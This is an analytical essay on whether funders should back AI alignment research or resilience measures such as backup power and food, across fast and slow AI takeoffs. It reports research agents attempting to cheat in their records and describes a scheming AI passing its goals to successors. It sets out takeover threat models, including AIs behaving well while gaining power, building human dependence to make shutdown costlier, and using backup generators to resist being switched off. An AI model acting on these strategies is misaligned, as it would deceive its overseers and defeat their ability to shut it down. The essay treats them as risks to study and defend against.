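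Some resilience measures don't help people to live through a deliberate blackout, so a funder has to choose carefully. Denkenberger and colleagues estimate that protecting the US grid against solar storms and nuclear electromagnetic pulses would cost roughly $20 billion. That would help to keep the power on in those disasters, but it wouldn't help people who have had to turn the grid off themselves. Similarly, some of the foods that researchers propose for a nuclear winter need working factories. Backup power can even make a rogue AI harder to shut down, since many data centres have their own generators. People need to be able to reach a switch that turns off the computers running the AI, while keeping the power on in hospitals.

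### Would the threat of a shutdown deter an AI?

If people could survive a shutdown, an AI might decide not to attempt a takeover. Gruetzemacher argues that a threat to cut the power must be credible to deter an AI, and it isn't very credible if everyone knows that mass starvation would follow. Good preparation also makes a takeover harder to plan, because the AI can't be sure how people will respond.

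Deterrence only works on an AI that plans ahead and weighs consequences. The agents in the 2026 incidents were trying to complete an exercise, and nothing suggests they considered how society might retaliate. Deterrence also wouldn't help with accidents, such as many AIs interacting too quickly for people to intervene. For these, Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit breakers like those that halt trading when share prices fall too fast. If a circuit breaker fails, it should leave the AIs disconnected.

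Capable AIs can get around the threat of a shutdown by avoiding anything that would justify one. Karnofsky expects hostile AIs to behave well most of the time while their numbers and power grow, just as revolutionaries avoid attacks that are bound to fail. There would probably be some warning signs, but people can go from peace to open revolt quickly when they see a chance of winning. Even if governments found an AI headquarters, they might not be sure what it was for. It might also have enough weapons and human allies to deter an attack, as many small countries do.

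Good behaviour also makes a later shutdown deadlier, because the longer AIs appear trustworthy, the more hospitals, farms and power companies come to depend on them. Suppose this dependence raises the deaths from a shutdown in the earlier example from 40 million to 800 million. Leaders would then have to be almost 20% sure of the threat, when 1% used to be enough. Backup supplies stay useful only if people can run them without AI, so staff need to practise.

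An AI that expects its developer to replace it within months may not have time to make society depend on it. Deterrence is therefore probably most useful against AIs that are capable enough to understand the threat but can't wait long.

### A superintelligence with rivals

A superintelligence would start with the same needs as weaker AIs and could probably meet them much faster, because it would be better at recruiting allies, hiding its work and designing robots. But it couldn't immediately replace all the people who repair power lines, mine metals and make computer chips. While it needed them, people could in principle stop it by refusing to work or cutting the power, unless it persuaded them that they had no reason to.

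Rival AIs would help most if at least one of them was aligned. It could notice a rogue AI's preparations that people had missed, which would make behaving well and waiting a weaker strategy. However, a general blackout would switch off the aligned AI along with the hostile one, leaving people without their best adviser during the emergency. To avoid this, engineers would have to build controls in advance that could cut power to some data centres and not others. No AI should be able to operate these controls remotely.

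Resilience helps little once hostile AIs control enough robots, factories and power stations to keep themselves running. AIs could reach that point at different levels of intelligence. A large population of human-level AIs with its own robot industry could be past it, while a much cleverer AI that still depended on rented servers and human engineers might not be. Governments could roughly estimate how close that point is by finding out how long data centres, power stations and chip factories would keep running without human workers.

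## How does takeoff speed change the value of alignment research?

Takeoff speed changes the value of alignment research, largely because it affects how many other people will work on alignment. So although resilience does the most good against weaker AIs and in slower takeoffs, a funder can't conclude from this alone that it beats alignment research in those cases.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2014), in *Strategic considerations about different speeds of AI takeoff*, expected a slow takeoff to attract far more safety research. The danger would seem imminent, and public support might match or exceed support for work on climate change. People might then do hundreds of times as much safety work as before. They would also know what kind of AI they were dealing with, which could make each year of work several times more valuable. A fast takeoff would leave no time for this, so most of the useful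 research would be work finished beforehand. Cotton-Barratt and Ord therefore hoped for a slow takeoff but advised safety researchers to prepare for a fast one.

### How much more is early work worth?

The argument relies on diminishing returns, and *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) estimates these for a closely related question. If people have little idea how hard a problem is, their estimates of the work needed to solve it could span several factors of ten. As a rough test, Cotton-Barratt suggests that no tenfold range of difficulty should get more than a 30% probability. Each doubling of the total work then adds roughly the same chance of success. If people would otherwise spend $1 billion, doubling that takes a hundredth of the money needed to double $100 billion, so the next dollar adds about a hundred times as much to the chance of success.

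Cotton-Barratt compared research for a world where AI arrives within 20 years with research for one where it arrives 20 to 70 years from now. The ratio of their values is the product of three ratios:

*value of early-AI research ÷ value of later-AI research = ratio of probabilities × ratio of relevance × (total work if AI comes later ÷ total work if it comes soon)*

Relevance here means how well today's research fits the AI that people eventually build. Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute estimated each ratio, and their median answers were 0.22, 1.5 and 10. Multiplying these medians implies that research for early AI is about 3.3 times as valuable, even though early AI seemed much less likely. But the researchers disagreed widely. Multiplying the lowest estimates gives a ratio of 0.12, and multiplying the highest gives 153.

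The same formula applies to takeoff speed. Suppose a fast takeoff has a 10% probability and a slow one would bring a hundred times as much alignment research. If today's work is equally relevant to both, research aimed at a fast takeoff is still about 11 times as valuable as research aimed at a slow one.

Early work can also attract more researchers, who then attract others. In a second model, Cotton-Barratt assumed that a 1% increase in the work done so far would lead to 1% more work at every later date. Under this assumption, research for later AI was about one and a half times as valuable as research for early AI. A funder who wants to help in a slow takeoff might therefore achieve more by training researchers than by paying for results now.

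### What if alignment is very hard?

All this assumes that a little extra work has a reasonable chance of determining whether alignment is solved. In 2017, a commenter on the original post asked whether the advice depended on how optimistic people were about solving alignment at each takeoff speed. If the problem needs far more work than a fast takeoff allows, a little more may achieve nothing.

The reply was that this justified only a modest adjustment, because none of the arguments about the difficulty of alignment seemed very robust. To see why confidence matters so much, suppose that people will have spent $1 billion on alignment research by the end of a fast takeoff, or $100 billion by the end of a slow one. The cost of solving alignment follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. With these invented numbers, an extra $100 million raises the chance of success as follows:

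| Best guess of the cost | Size of one standard deviation | Gain in a fast takeoff | Gain in a slow takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | A factor of 10 | 1.0 points | 0.01 points |
| $100 billion | A factor of 10 | 0.23 points | 0.02 points |
| $100 billion | A factor of 1.8 | Practically zero | 0.07 points |

Making the problem ten times harder cuts the gain in a fast takeoff by about three-quarters, but the gain is still more than ten times as large as in a slow takeoff. The gain disappears only when the funder is also confident about the cost. According to the reply, that confidence would require a very good understanding of what the problem is, and good reason to trust that understanding.

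Time can also limit what alignment research achieves. If alignment needs five years of experiments, each of which depends on the one before, and superintelligence is three years away, another $100 million may not help at all. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024), a nonprofit that has long worked on alignment, had become more doubtful that technical alignment research would succeed in time unless policy gave the field longer. It expected to prioritize policy and communications over research.

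Jan Leike, who has led alignment teams at OpenAI and Anthropic, is more hopeful than MIRI. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike is more optimistic about alignment than ever before, but says the work isn't finished. In a fast takeoff, Leike and MIRI would probably value the same research grant very differently. A funder who can't tell which of them is right should average their estimates. The average could still be high even if the research has only a modest chance of being useful.

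Alignment research also has an advantage over resilience in a fast takeoff, regardless of how many people work on alignment, because an attempted takeover would almost certainly succeed.

### Which work would others leave undone?

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research argued in 2022 that takeoff speed also changes which alignment research is worth doing. In a fast takeoff, the risk never looks much more obvious than it does today, so people who already worry about catastrophe have to do most of the research. They should simply try to solve the problem. In a slow takeoff, many alignment problems appear first in weaker commercial systems. Companies do a lot of work on these problems for their own reasons, so people who start early should look for the parts companies are likely to neglect.

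For example, a company has good reason to stop its chatbot from inventing legal cases, because customers complain. It has less reason to study an AI that behaves perfectly until it is strong enough to take over, because customers would see nothing wrong before then. Suppose a slow takeoff brings a hundred times as much alignment research overall as a fast one, but only five times as much on this second problem. By the rule that value falls in proportion to total work, the next dollar spent on the second problem is worth a fifth of what it would be in a fast takeoff, rather than a hundredth.

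Early work can also matter in a slow takeoff because many new researchers can't speed everything up. Some experiments have to follow others, and developers need time to learn and adopt a new method. Cotton-Barratt and Ord accepted that doing work in sequence has some benefits but thought the amount of extra research would probably outweigh them. That seems reasonable for problems that people can divide up, but less convincing for a safety standard that every developer has to follow.

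Crowding affects resilience as well. If a slow takeoff frightens the public into paying for alignment research, the public will probably also pay for secure software and disease defences. So a funder who divides the value of alignment research by a hundred in a slow takeoff should also lower the value of resilience. The defences that keep most of their value are those that others would start too late, such as cleaner air in millions of buildings.

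### Could AIs do the missing research?

In 2014, people would have had to do most of the extra alignment research in a slow takeoff. AIs now do some of that research, so a fast takeoff could leave a smaller shortage of it than Cotton-Barratt and Ord expected.

In Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, Claude models searched the literature, then proposed and tested training methods to reduce ten kinds of failure, including deception and flattery. They improved the benchmark scores for all ten. In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 spent 60 hours trying more than 50 ways to fix an early version of a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8. The best fix closed 65% of the gap between the early version's score and a perfect score, while the version Anthropic released closed 72%.

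A three-month takeoff has time for 36 such runs one after another, and a developer could run many more in parallel. If AIs did most of the alignment research during the takeoff, there would be much more of it than humans alone could produce, and the next dollar spent on it today would be worth less.

But this works only if the AIs do honest research and people can tell whether the research succeeded. Anthropic found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 records of its research agents' work. Anthropic caught them partly because the model still tended to reveal its intentions in its written reasoning, and future models might not. The benchmarks covered fairly narrow failures, and Anthropic didn't test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training.

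In an interview with 80,000 Hours, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), Ord warns that AI might also speed up the development of new capabilities more than it speeds up alignment. Society would then reach each level of capability with less safety research than it would have had at a slower pace. Ord adds that a scheming AI that helped design its successor could pass on its own goals, so one misaligned model could compromise all the later ones.

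Early research on checking AI-written alignment work may be especially valuable in a fast takeoff. If human researchers had time to do only 1% of the alignment work, a reliable way to check the other 99% would be worth far more than a small increase in their own share.

### What Forethought found about timelines

The argument about neglected scenarios has become common in debates about AI timelines, meaning how long it will take to develop AI of a given ability. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) separates two things a funder needs to know, the probability of a scenario and what it calls leverage, the impact that people can have if the scenario happens.

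Forethought compares worlds in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. It concludes that work to prevent an AI takeover probably has the most leverage if that automation happens in 2 to 10 years. Direct work has the most leverage if automation comes early in that range, and funding if it comes late.

If little time remains, trained people are scarcer than money. Experienced researchers and policymakers can start immediately, but new projects can't hire and train people fast enough to use tens of billions of dollars well. With more time, funders can build organisations gradually and might also be able to pay for large numbers of human-level AI researchers that people can still control. But governments and other donors would also have longer to notice the problem and might solve much of it anyway.

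Preventing a takeover is worth more if a better future follows, so Forethought also estimates how good that future would be. In its two estimates, the future is 29% and 54% more valuable if AI research is automated by 2035 rather than 2027, mainly because a handful of people are less likely to seize nearly all power. On the higher estimate, a project that would lower takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would have to lower it by more than 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario to have greater leverage. Forethought puts little trust in these figures and says that making the estimates on a different day could easily have reversed the order of the two scenarios.

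None of this is directly about takeoff speed, but Forethought expects that later takeoffs will tend to be slower, for two reasons. If each improvement in AI is hard to achieve, AI takes longer to arrive and improves more slowly afterwards. AI can also probably automate software improvements sooner than chip production, which is a slower process.

The finding doesn't rank alignment research against resilience either, because work to prevent a takeover can include both. But it casts doubt on one simple reading of the 2014 argument. If money does the most good when there is time to spend it well, and longer timelines tend to bring slower takeoffs, then a large funder's alignment budget may achieve more in a slow takeoff than the crowding argument implies. A researcher who can start immediately has a better reason than the funder to concentrate on fast takeoffs.

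How neglected a scenario is also depends on how many others have followed the same advice. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Ord recommends that governments and academics do more to prepare for AI arriving early, but suspects that AI safety specialists may already be doing too much of this and thinks they underrate projects that take five years or more to pay off. Ord gives transformative AI about a one in five chance of arriving within five years, so a project that needs five years loses only about a fifth of its expected value. If most specialists prepare for a fast takeoff for similar reasons, that work will become less neglected, and an extra dollar spent on it will lose some of its advantage.

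### When strategy changes the probabilities

So far, the funder has only had to decide which scenario to prepare for, but some spending also changes how likely each scenario is. Cotton-Barratt and Ord thought it might be reasonable for technical researchers to assume a fast takeoff, because early research matters most if takeoff is fast. But they thought it was a mistake to assume this when choosing an overall strategy, because the strategy might make a fast takeoff more or less likely.

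Cotton-Barratt and Ord gave the example of AI modelled closely on the brain. Such a system might be very hard to understand and control, so anyone who took a fast takeoff for granted would want developers to avoid it. But if the system is hard to understand, it may also be less able to improve itself, which would make a fast takeoff less likely. Because a slow takeoff seemed much safer, they thought the brain-like design might be preferable. They also worried that warning people about the power of self-improving AI could encourage someone to build it.

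Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a fast takeoff has a 40% probability. The risk of catastrophe is 50% in a fast takeoff and 10% in a slow one, so the overall risk is 26%. An alignment project that cuts the risk in a fast takeoff to 47% lowers the overall risk to 24.8%. A policy that cuts the probability of a fast takeoff to 35% lowers the overall risk to 24%. That policy makes neither kind of takeoff safer, so a funder who assumed a fast takeoff would value it at zero.

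The alignment project could do harm if its results also helped developers build more capable AI. If it raised the probability of a fast takeoff by a little over three percentage points, the added danger would cancel its benefit. Resilience projects such as better air filters or backup food are unlikely to speed up AI research. A funder using a break-even probability to compare the two therefore has to check whether either grant would change the probability of a fast takeoff.

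Governments could change takeoff speed much more directly than a grant to researchers could. Ord favours a moratorium on superintelligence and mentions forms such as a cap on how much AI capabilities can grow each year or how much computing power companies can use to automate AI research. Slowing a takeoff would also make resilience more valuable. But Ord acknowledges that a moratorium could backfire. If companies kept buying chips while it lasted, many could end up just below the cap with far more computing power than they have today, and lifting the moratorium could start the race it was meant to prevent.

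## What do the published cost-effectiveness models assume about AI?

David Denkenberger, Anders Sandberg, Ross Tieman and Joshua Pearce have published two papers comparing a form of resilience with research on AI safety, a category close to alignment research. The first, from 2021, covers preparation for a worldwide loss of electricity and industry. The second, *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* (2022), covers foods that people could produce if smoke from a nuclear war blocked the sun.

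In both models, the first dollars spent on resilience had at least a 98% probability of doing more good than another dollar for AI safety. But the modeled benefits of resilience come from protecting people from disasters such as solar storms and nuclear wars. Neither model includes an estimate of how well resilience would work against a hostile AI.

Three of the four authors also have ties to the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a nonprofit that Denkenberger co-founded and that could receive some of the money. Two of the four have published on AI safety.

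### Preparing for a world without electricity

The 2021 programme would cost roughly $30–50 million. About $5 million of that would buy ten shortwave radio stations that can transmit across oceans, plus 4,000 simpler receivers. Their owners would keep them unplugged so that an electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear weapon couldn't reach them through the grid. About 80% of the world's population would then live within a day's journey of a receiver, even without motor vehicles. The rest would pay for government plans and for instructions on things like treating water and making farm tools by hand. Researchers would test the instructions on untrained people.

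Denkenberger and colleagues measure the benefit as a share of humanity's long-term potential, meaning all the value that people and their descendants could create. Extinction would destroy all of that potential, while a collapse might destroy part of it, for example if civilisation never recovered or if the survivors had worse values that made later catastrophes more likely.

The comparison has two versions with nearly the same structure. Model 1 mostly uses Denkenberger's estimates and a poll of the audience at a 2018 conference on effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. Model 2 uses Sandberg's estimates. Their average inputs for a near-total loss of industry are as follows:

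| Input | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the programme | $30 million | $50 million |
| Years for which it stays useful | 25 | 20 |
| Chance of the catastrophe each year | 0.3% | 0.09% |
| Long-term potential lost if it happens | 16% | 7% |
| Share of that loss the programme prevents | 40% | 3% |

In Model 1, the chance of the catastrophe over 25 years is about 7.5%. Multiplying by the 16% loss gives an expected loss of 1.2% of humanity's potential, and the programme prevents 40% of that, or 0.48%. The same steps in Model 2 give about 0.004%. Per dollar, Model 1's programme is therefore about 200 times as good, and the largest single reason is that the conference audience thought preparation would work 13 times as well as Sandberg did. (Both models also count smaller disasters that disable a tenth of the world's industry.)

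The poll offered only four ranges for the loss of potential, and the highest ran from 10% to 100%. Half of the audience chose that range, and Denkenberger and colleagues recorded all of their answers as 30%. Someone who thought the catastrophe would destroy 12% of humanity's potential therefore counted the same as someone who thought it would destroy 90%.

### Food without sunlight

The 2022 comparison follows the same method. Its main catastrophe is an accidental full-scale nuclear war between the United States and Russia that blocks enough sunlight to ruin harvests for years. People could then eat seaweed, mushrooms grown on wood, sugar made from plant fibre, or protein from bacteria that feed on natural gas. Before the war, the programme would pay for research, pilot projects and planning.

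One version relies partly on a survey that ALLFED sent to 32 researchers who study global catastrophes. Eight replied, of whom two were authors of the paper and four had ties to ALLFED. On average, the eight thought that the war would destroy 42% of humanity's potential and that about $100 million of preparation would prevent 30% of that loss. Sandberg again supplied the other version, in which the war destroys 7% of humanity's potential and preparation prevents 20% of that loss.

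This time the two versions gave similar results, but for different reasons. The survey version assumes that preparations stay useful for an average of 20 years, while Sandberg assumed about 75, roughly the time industry takes to replace its factories and equipment. With average inputs, Sandberg's programme saves about 0.5% of humanity's potential, but this would drop to 0.14% if the preparations stayed useful for only 20 years. His favourable result depends heavily on nothing, including AI, making the preparations obsolete for several decades.

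### How far ahead is resilience?

Each version calculated its result 32,000 times, drawing a new value for every uncertain input each time. For the 2021 programme as a whole, Model 1's results differed by a factor of about 8,000 between the 5th percentile, 0.00004% of humanity's potential per $1 million, and the 95th, 0.3%. In Model 2, the same percentiles were 0.00001% and 0.0008%. For AI safety, they were 0.0000008% and 0.0005%.

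The table shows how many times as much good a dollar of resilience does, on average, as the next dollar for AI safety. The percentage in brackets is the probability that resilience is better.

| Version | First dollars | Whole programme, on average | Last dollar of the programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity, Model 1 | 5,000 (over 99%) | 100 (95%) | 20 (88%) |
| Electricity, Model 2 | 20 (99%) | 0.2 (76%) | 0.05 (50%) |
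| Food, survey | 400 (98%) | 20 (92%) | 6 (84%) |
| Food, Sandberg | 100 (99%) | 10 (97%) | 3 to 4 (93%) |

In Model 2, the electricity resilience programme as a whole has a 76% chance of being better than AI safety, but on average it does only a fifth as much good. The average is higher for AI safety because it has a small chance of being extremely valuable. For example, if a dollar spent on resilience always does one unit of good, while a dollar spent on AI safety has a 90% chance of doing half a unit and a 10% chance of doing 100 units, then resilience does more good 90% of the time, but AI safety does more than ten times as much good on average.

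Denkenberger and colleagues consider the probabilities more robust than the ratios, because a few extreme runs can change an average a lot. That is a reasonable worry about the calculation, but a funder who wants to do the most expected good needs the averages. For that funder, a 76% chance of being more cost-effective isn't a reason to choose an option that does a fifth as much good on average.

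The first dollar is worth more than the last because the models assume logarithmic returns, meaning that the value of the next dollar is inversely proportional to the total already spent. By 2021, people had spent less than $100,000 on preparing for a loss of industry. If the next dollar was then worth 20 times as much as one for AI safety, as in Model 2, a dollar for either would be worth the same once total spending on preparation reached about $2 million. In Model 1, that point would come at about $500 million, far more than the programme costs. Model 1 therefore supports funding the whole programme, while Model 2 supports funding only about a twenty-fifth of it.

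Neither result means that resilience should get the larger budget. The University of Alaska Fairbanks' *New Paper on Artificial Intelligence, Solar Storms and Pandemics* explains that AI safety should get more money in total, but that work on electricity catastrophes is generally more cost-effective now because it is so neglected.

### What is inside the AI safety submodel?

Denkenberger and colleagues adapted their estimate for AI safety from earlier work by Owen Cotton-Barratt, Daniel Dewey and a group called the Oxford Prioritisation Project. The 2022 version has seven inputs. With their average values, the calculation goes like this:

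1. The risk that AI destroys humanity's potential is about 5.4%. This combines two estimates, one that multiplies the total existential risk this century by AI's share of it, and one that guesses the AI risk directly.
2. About 500 researchers will be working on AI safety by the time dangerous systems arrive. Doubling the total work would avert 3% of the bad outcomes.
3. The first extra researcher therefore averts about 0.008% of the bad outcomes. This is 1.4 times the average for the 500 extra researchers, because of diminishing returns.
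4. Each new researcher eventually brings the field's total up by 2.3 people, counting themselves, which raises the figure to about 0.02%.
5. Multiplying by the 5.4% risk gives a gain of about 0.001% of humanity's potential. A researcher's whole career costs $6 million, so the gain per $1 million is about 0.0002%.

None of the seven inputs is takeoff speed or AI capability. The submodel doesn't distinguish a superintelligence that arrives in a month from a weaker system that people could contain, and it doesn't model whether defences could stop either one. The 3% in the second step has to account for all of this. Its 5th and 95th percentiles are 0.1% and 10%, so the range might be wide enough to cover many scenarios, but a funder can't tell which scenario produces which value.

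A single average can also be misleading when the number of researchers depends on the takeoff. Suppose a fast takeoff would leave only 100 researchers in the field, a slow one would bring 10,000, and each is equally likely. The average is 5,050 researchers, but an extra researcher is worth far more in the smaller field, so their average value across the two cases equals their value in a field of about 200. A model that used 5,050 would therefore undervalue alignment research by a factor of about 25.

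A funder who put the risk from AI at 50% instead of 5.4%, and changed nothing else, would value AI safety about nine times as highly. That would be enough to put AI safety ahead of the last dollar spent on resilient foods in both 2022 versions.

Denkenberger and colleagues tested how sensitive their results were to the inputs for resilience, but not to those for AI safety, on the grounds that the earlier project had already discussed the uncertainties.

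### Is $3 billion still the right margin?

Both comparisons value AI safety at the point where people have spent $3 billion on it, the cost of 500 researchers at $6 million each. In 2022, donors had pledged over $1 billion, and Denkenberger and colleagues put actual spending at about $10 million a year, so the $3 billion was a forecast of eventual spending.

The annual figure is now badly out of date. In 2026 the OpenAI Foundation alone was finalising more than $130 million in grants under a heading that includes alignment research. But the model depends on the total by the time dangerous systems arrive, and those grants would be a small part of $3 billion even if all of the money counted as AI safety. Under logarithmic returns, the next dollar for AI safety would be worth a tenth as much if the total were $30 billion instead, and three times as much if it were $1 billion.

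The price of research has also changed. The submodel assumes that a funder pays for human careers, but AI agents can now run some alignment experiments. If $6 million buys ten times as much useful research as it did in 2022, an additional dollar buys more research, but so does every other funder's dollar. With logarithmic returns, these two effects cancel out if the saving applies equally to all research. A funder gains an advantage only by paying for work that AI can't yet do cheaply or that others neglect.

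The same updating applies to resilience. If people have spent $1 million on preparing for a loss of industry since 2021, the first-dollar ratio of 20 in Model 2 has fallen to about 2. The 99% figure also applies to the first dollar, which somebody may already have spent.

### Where does resilience get its score?

The disasters in the 2021 comparison include extreme solar storms, nuclear electromagnetic pulses, cyberattacks and pandemics so severe that workers stay at home. Denkenberger and colleagues give no separate probability for a deliberate blackout used against a rogue AI. An AI could also cause a cyberattack or, in the 2022 comparison, a nuclear war, but the models don't separate those cases from the others.

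A funder concerned only with AI risk would have to exclude losses that AI doesn't cause. If AI caused 5% of the expected loss in every version (an invented figure), the average dollar spent on the electricity programme would be worth 5 times as much as one spent on AI safety in Model 1, and a hundredth as much in Model 2. The average dollar spent on resilient foods would be worth as much as one spent on AI safety in the survey version, and half as much in Sandberg's.

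Those ratios would still leave out some benefits of resilience against AI. Neither comparison counts the chance that leaders will order a blackout in time because they know people can survive it, or the chance that better-defended targets will deter an AI from attacking. So the models can't show whether resilience is useful against AI.

Resilience also scores high because it was neglected. In 2021, the $3 billion assumed for AI safety was at least 30,000 times what people had spent on preparing for a loss of industry. If doubling the money in either field did equal good, logarithmic returns would make the next dollar for resilience worth 30,000 times as much as the next dollar for AI safety. In Model 1, it is worth only 5,000 times as much, which implies that doubling the money for AI safety would do about six times as much good as doubling the money for resilience. In Model 2, it would do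 about 1,500 times as much good. In both models, AI is a much more important problem than loss of industry, but resilience comes out ahead at first because it had almost no funding.

### What if AI arrives before the solar storm?

Takeoff enters the models only indirectly, through the number of years for which preparation stays useful. Denkenberger and colleagues write in the 2022 paper that the arrival of human-level AI would cut short the value of resilient foods, because the AI would either destroy humanity or provide technology that made the foods unnecessary.

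The 25 years in Model 1 of the electricity programme are based on how long radio equipment lasts and how long instructions and government plans stay relevant, and have little to do with AI. If a fast takeoff ended the useful period after 5 years, a fifth of the benefit would remain. A 50% chance of that would reduce the expected benefit to 60% of the original figure, the average of 100% and 20%. The same assumptions would reduce the expected benefit of Sandberg's 75-year food programme to 53%.

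A cut to 60% is small compared with the disagreement between the models. It lowers the electricity programme's average value from 100 to 60 times that of AI safety in Model 1, and from 0.2 to 0.12 times in Model 2. It would change the ranking only if resilience had started out less than 1.7 times as good as AI safety. Even if the early takeoff were certain, the average dollar spent on the programme in Model 1 would still do 20 times as much good as a dollar spent on AI safety.

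The date of the takeoff matters more here than its speed. A two-month takeoff that begins in 2060 leaves the whole 25 years intact, while a ten-year takeoff that has already begun might shorten them. Preparation also takes time. If the programme took two years to set up and AI ended its useful life five years from now, people would get three years of protection instead of five.

The years before a takeoff could also be more dangerous. In 2021, Denkenberger and colleagues knew of no numerical estimate for the chance of a coordinated cyberattack on electricity grids. AI has become much better at hacking since then. Suppose AI-assisted attacks raised the annual chance of losing industry from 0.3% to 3% for the five years before the takeoff. The total chance over those five years would be about 14%, compared with about 7% over 25 years at the old rate. The programme would then be worth more despite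 its shorter life, provided it worked as well against a cyberattack as against a solar storm.

An early takeoff would also change the value of AI safety, possibly by more than it changes the value of resilience. If it left a tenth as much time and money for safety research, logarithmic returns would make the next dollar ten times as valuable. At a 50% probability of early takeoff, the expected value of AI safety would rise to 5.5 times the original, while that of the electricity programme in Model 1 would fall to 60% of the original. Resilience would keep about a ninth of its former advantage over AI safety. Most of that reduction would come from the scarcity of safety research, and a small part from the loss of useful years.

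### Do the results survive review?

The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research, published three reviews of the 2022 paper. Alex Bates, Anca Hanea and Scott Janzwood gave it overall scores of 40, 80 and 65 out of 100, respectively (Taylor 2023, *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*). The two higher scores are weaker evidence about the central result than they seem, because Hanea, a specialist in modelling uncertainty, had no background in catastrophic risk, and Janzwood, a political scientist and a friend of Sandberg's, said he wasn't qualified to judge the methods.

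Bates, who has worked on cost-effectiveness analysis for ten years, was the most critical. He thought the paper made an important case for taking fragile food supplies seriously, but that it would be premature to move money from AI risk to resilient foods based on it.

Bates objected mainly to the comparison itself. The ratio of the value of resilience to the value of AI safety can be high because resilience is very good or because the model of AI safety is very poor. He wanted resilient foods compared with doing nothing. If food prices soared after a disaster, companies might develop some of the foods for profit, in which case the donors' money would have achieved less.

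The authors replied that they could have used a different benchmark, the last dollar given by the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy. They calculated that resilient foods would be about 10,000 times as cost-effective as that dollar. I don't find this reassuring, because a gap that large is at least as likely to come from optimistic inputs as from a bargain that large funders have missed.

Bates also doubted the cost estimate. In the survey version, spending a little over $80 million in advance prevents a large part of the long-term damage from a nuclear war, which Bates called absurd on its face. This version assumes that once researchers have developed the foods, people can still get the raw materials, share the knowledge and distribute the results after the war. The authors agreed that their cost estimate was probably too low and said they had since raised it. They added that they had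 omitted several ways a nuclear war could start, and that including these would make preparation more valuable.

A further dispute concerns the first dollars spent, where resilience looks best. Bates read the model as describing an invention, which would mean that early money achieves nothing by itself because there is no new food until the research is finished. The modellers replied that some early research and planning is inexpensive and raises the chance of success. If so, a small grant could be very cost-effective. If Bates is right, a funder should ignore the 98% and 99% figures and use the average for the whole programme. In the electricity comparison, that average is a ratio of 100 or 0.2, depending on whose estimates the funder trusts.

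Denkenberger and colleagues argue that their results are robust because reversing them takes several pessimistic inputs at once. For the first dollars, AI safety came out ahead only when they changed seven inputs in Model 1 of the electricity comparison, four in Model 2, and three or five in the food comparison. But they moved each input no further than the 5th or 95th percentile of its range. Bates objected that the ranges could be wrong. This seems fairly likely, since some of them come from eight people.

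The authors told The Unjournal that they wanted to attract more money to resilient foods, not to take it from AI safety. ALLFED goes further in its summary of the paper, using the 84% figure to suggest that resilient foods should be a top priority. Neither position depends on resilient foods being useful against AI.

### Do other models separate the scenarios?

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones starts from what people already pay to avoid dying. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than the United States produces per person in a year. Spread over 20 years, that would justify spending about 5% of national income annually. Jones's formal model supports spending at least 1% a year in most of the cases he considers, even with no weight on future generations. For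 the United States, 1% is about $300 billion a year, a hundred times the $3 billion total that Denkenberger and colleagues assumed for AI safety.

How much is worth spending depends on how effectively the spending reduces the risk. Jones models the effectiveness of mitigation in general, without separate values for alignment research and resilience or for fast and slow takeoffs. The model can therefore support a much larger total budget without showing how to divide it. If nothing could reduce the risk in a fast takeoff, the right amount to spend on that scenario would be zero, however many lives were at stake.

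People have seen the need for a more detailed model for about a decade. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that funds work on AI risk, published a proposal for one that would estimate the value of extra resources for AI safety under different scenarios. One uncertainty was whether the first human-level AI would quickly be followed by something better, which is close to asking how fast takeoff will be. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt*, lists a recommended grant of $119,670, apparently for this project. The proposal compares kinds of AI safety work, such as direct research now and training people for later, and doesn't mention backup food or power.

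A newer tool, the cross-cause cost-effectiveness model from the research group Rethink Priorities, covers more causes and lets users compare work on existential risk with global health and animal welfare. It helps donors choose between malaria nets and AI safety. To compare alignment research with resilience, they would need estimates of each one's effect in a fast takeoff, in a slow takeoff and against a limited rogue AI, and would have to supply most of those numbers themselves.

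## How likely is each scenario?

No takeoff has ever happened, so a funder has to estimate the probability of a fast one from models of AI progress, surveys, and evidence of how much AI already speeds up its own development. That last kind of evidence changed a lot in the autumn of 2026.

### What forecasters expected

The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit that Kokotajlo leads, maintains one of the most detailed models of takeoff, the *AI Futures Model* (2025). The model predicts when AI will fully automate coding and when it will become superintelligent. The December 2025 update put full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind AI 2027 did. Much of the change came from the forecasters' lower estimate of how much AI would speed up AI research before it could do all of the coding.

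METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a simpler alternative to the AI Futures Model, with 8 parameters instead of 33. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), the median date for automating more than 99% of AI research and development is late 2032, if computing power and algorithms keep improving at the rates of early 2026. The same note reports that the AI Futures Model predicts superintelligence in about mid-2031.

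Neither those dates nor expert surveys show how fast takeoff would be. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, asked a panel of AI specialists which of three scenarios the world would most resemble by 2030. On average they gave 23% to a "rapid" scenario, in which AI can do years of research in days or weeks, and 28% to a slow one, in which AI is still mainly a useful assistant. But the world could reach the rapid scenario through steady progress over five years, which would be a slow takeoff.

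Forethought's 2025 paper *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* directly estimates how fast AI would progress once it can do all AI research, assuming that companies get no additional chips after that point. Forethought gives roughly a 60% chance that at least three years of progress, at the recent pace, would then happen in less than a year, and roughly a 20% chance that ten years of progress would.

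The probability of a fast takeoff depends on how far superintelligence is from human-level AI. If the gap is three years of ordinary progress, a funder should use a probability of about 60%, and if it is ten years, about 20%. Both figures assume that AI automates AI research, which might not happen.

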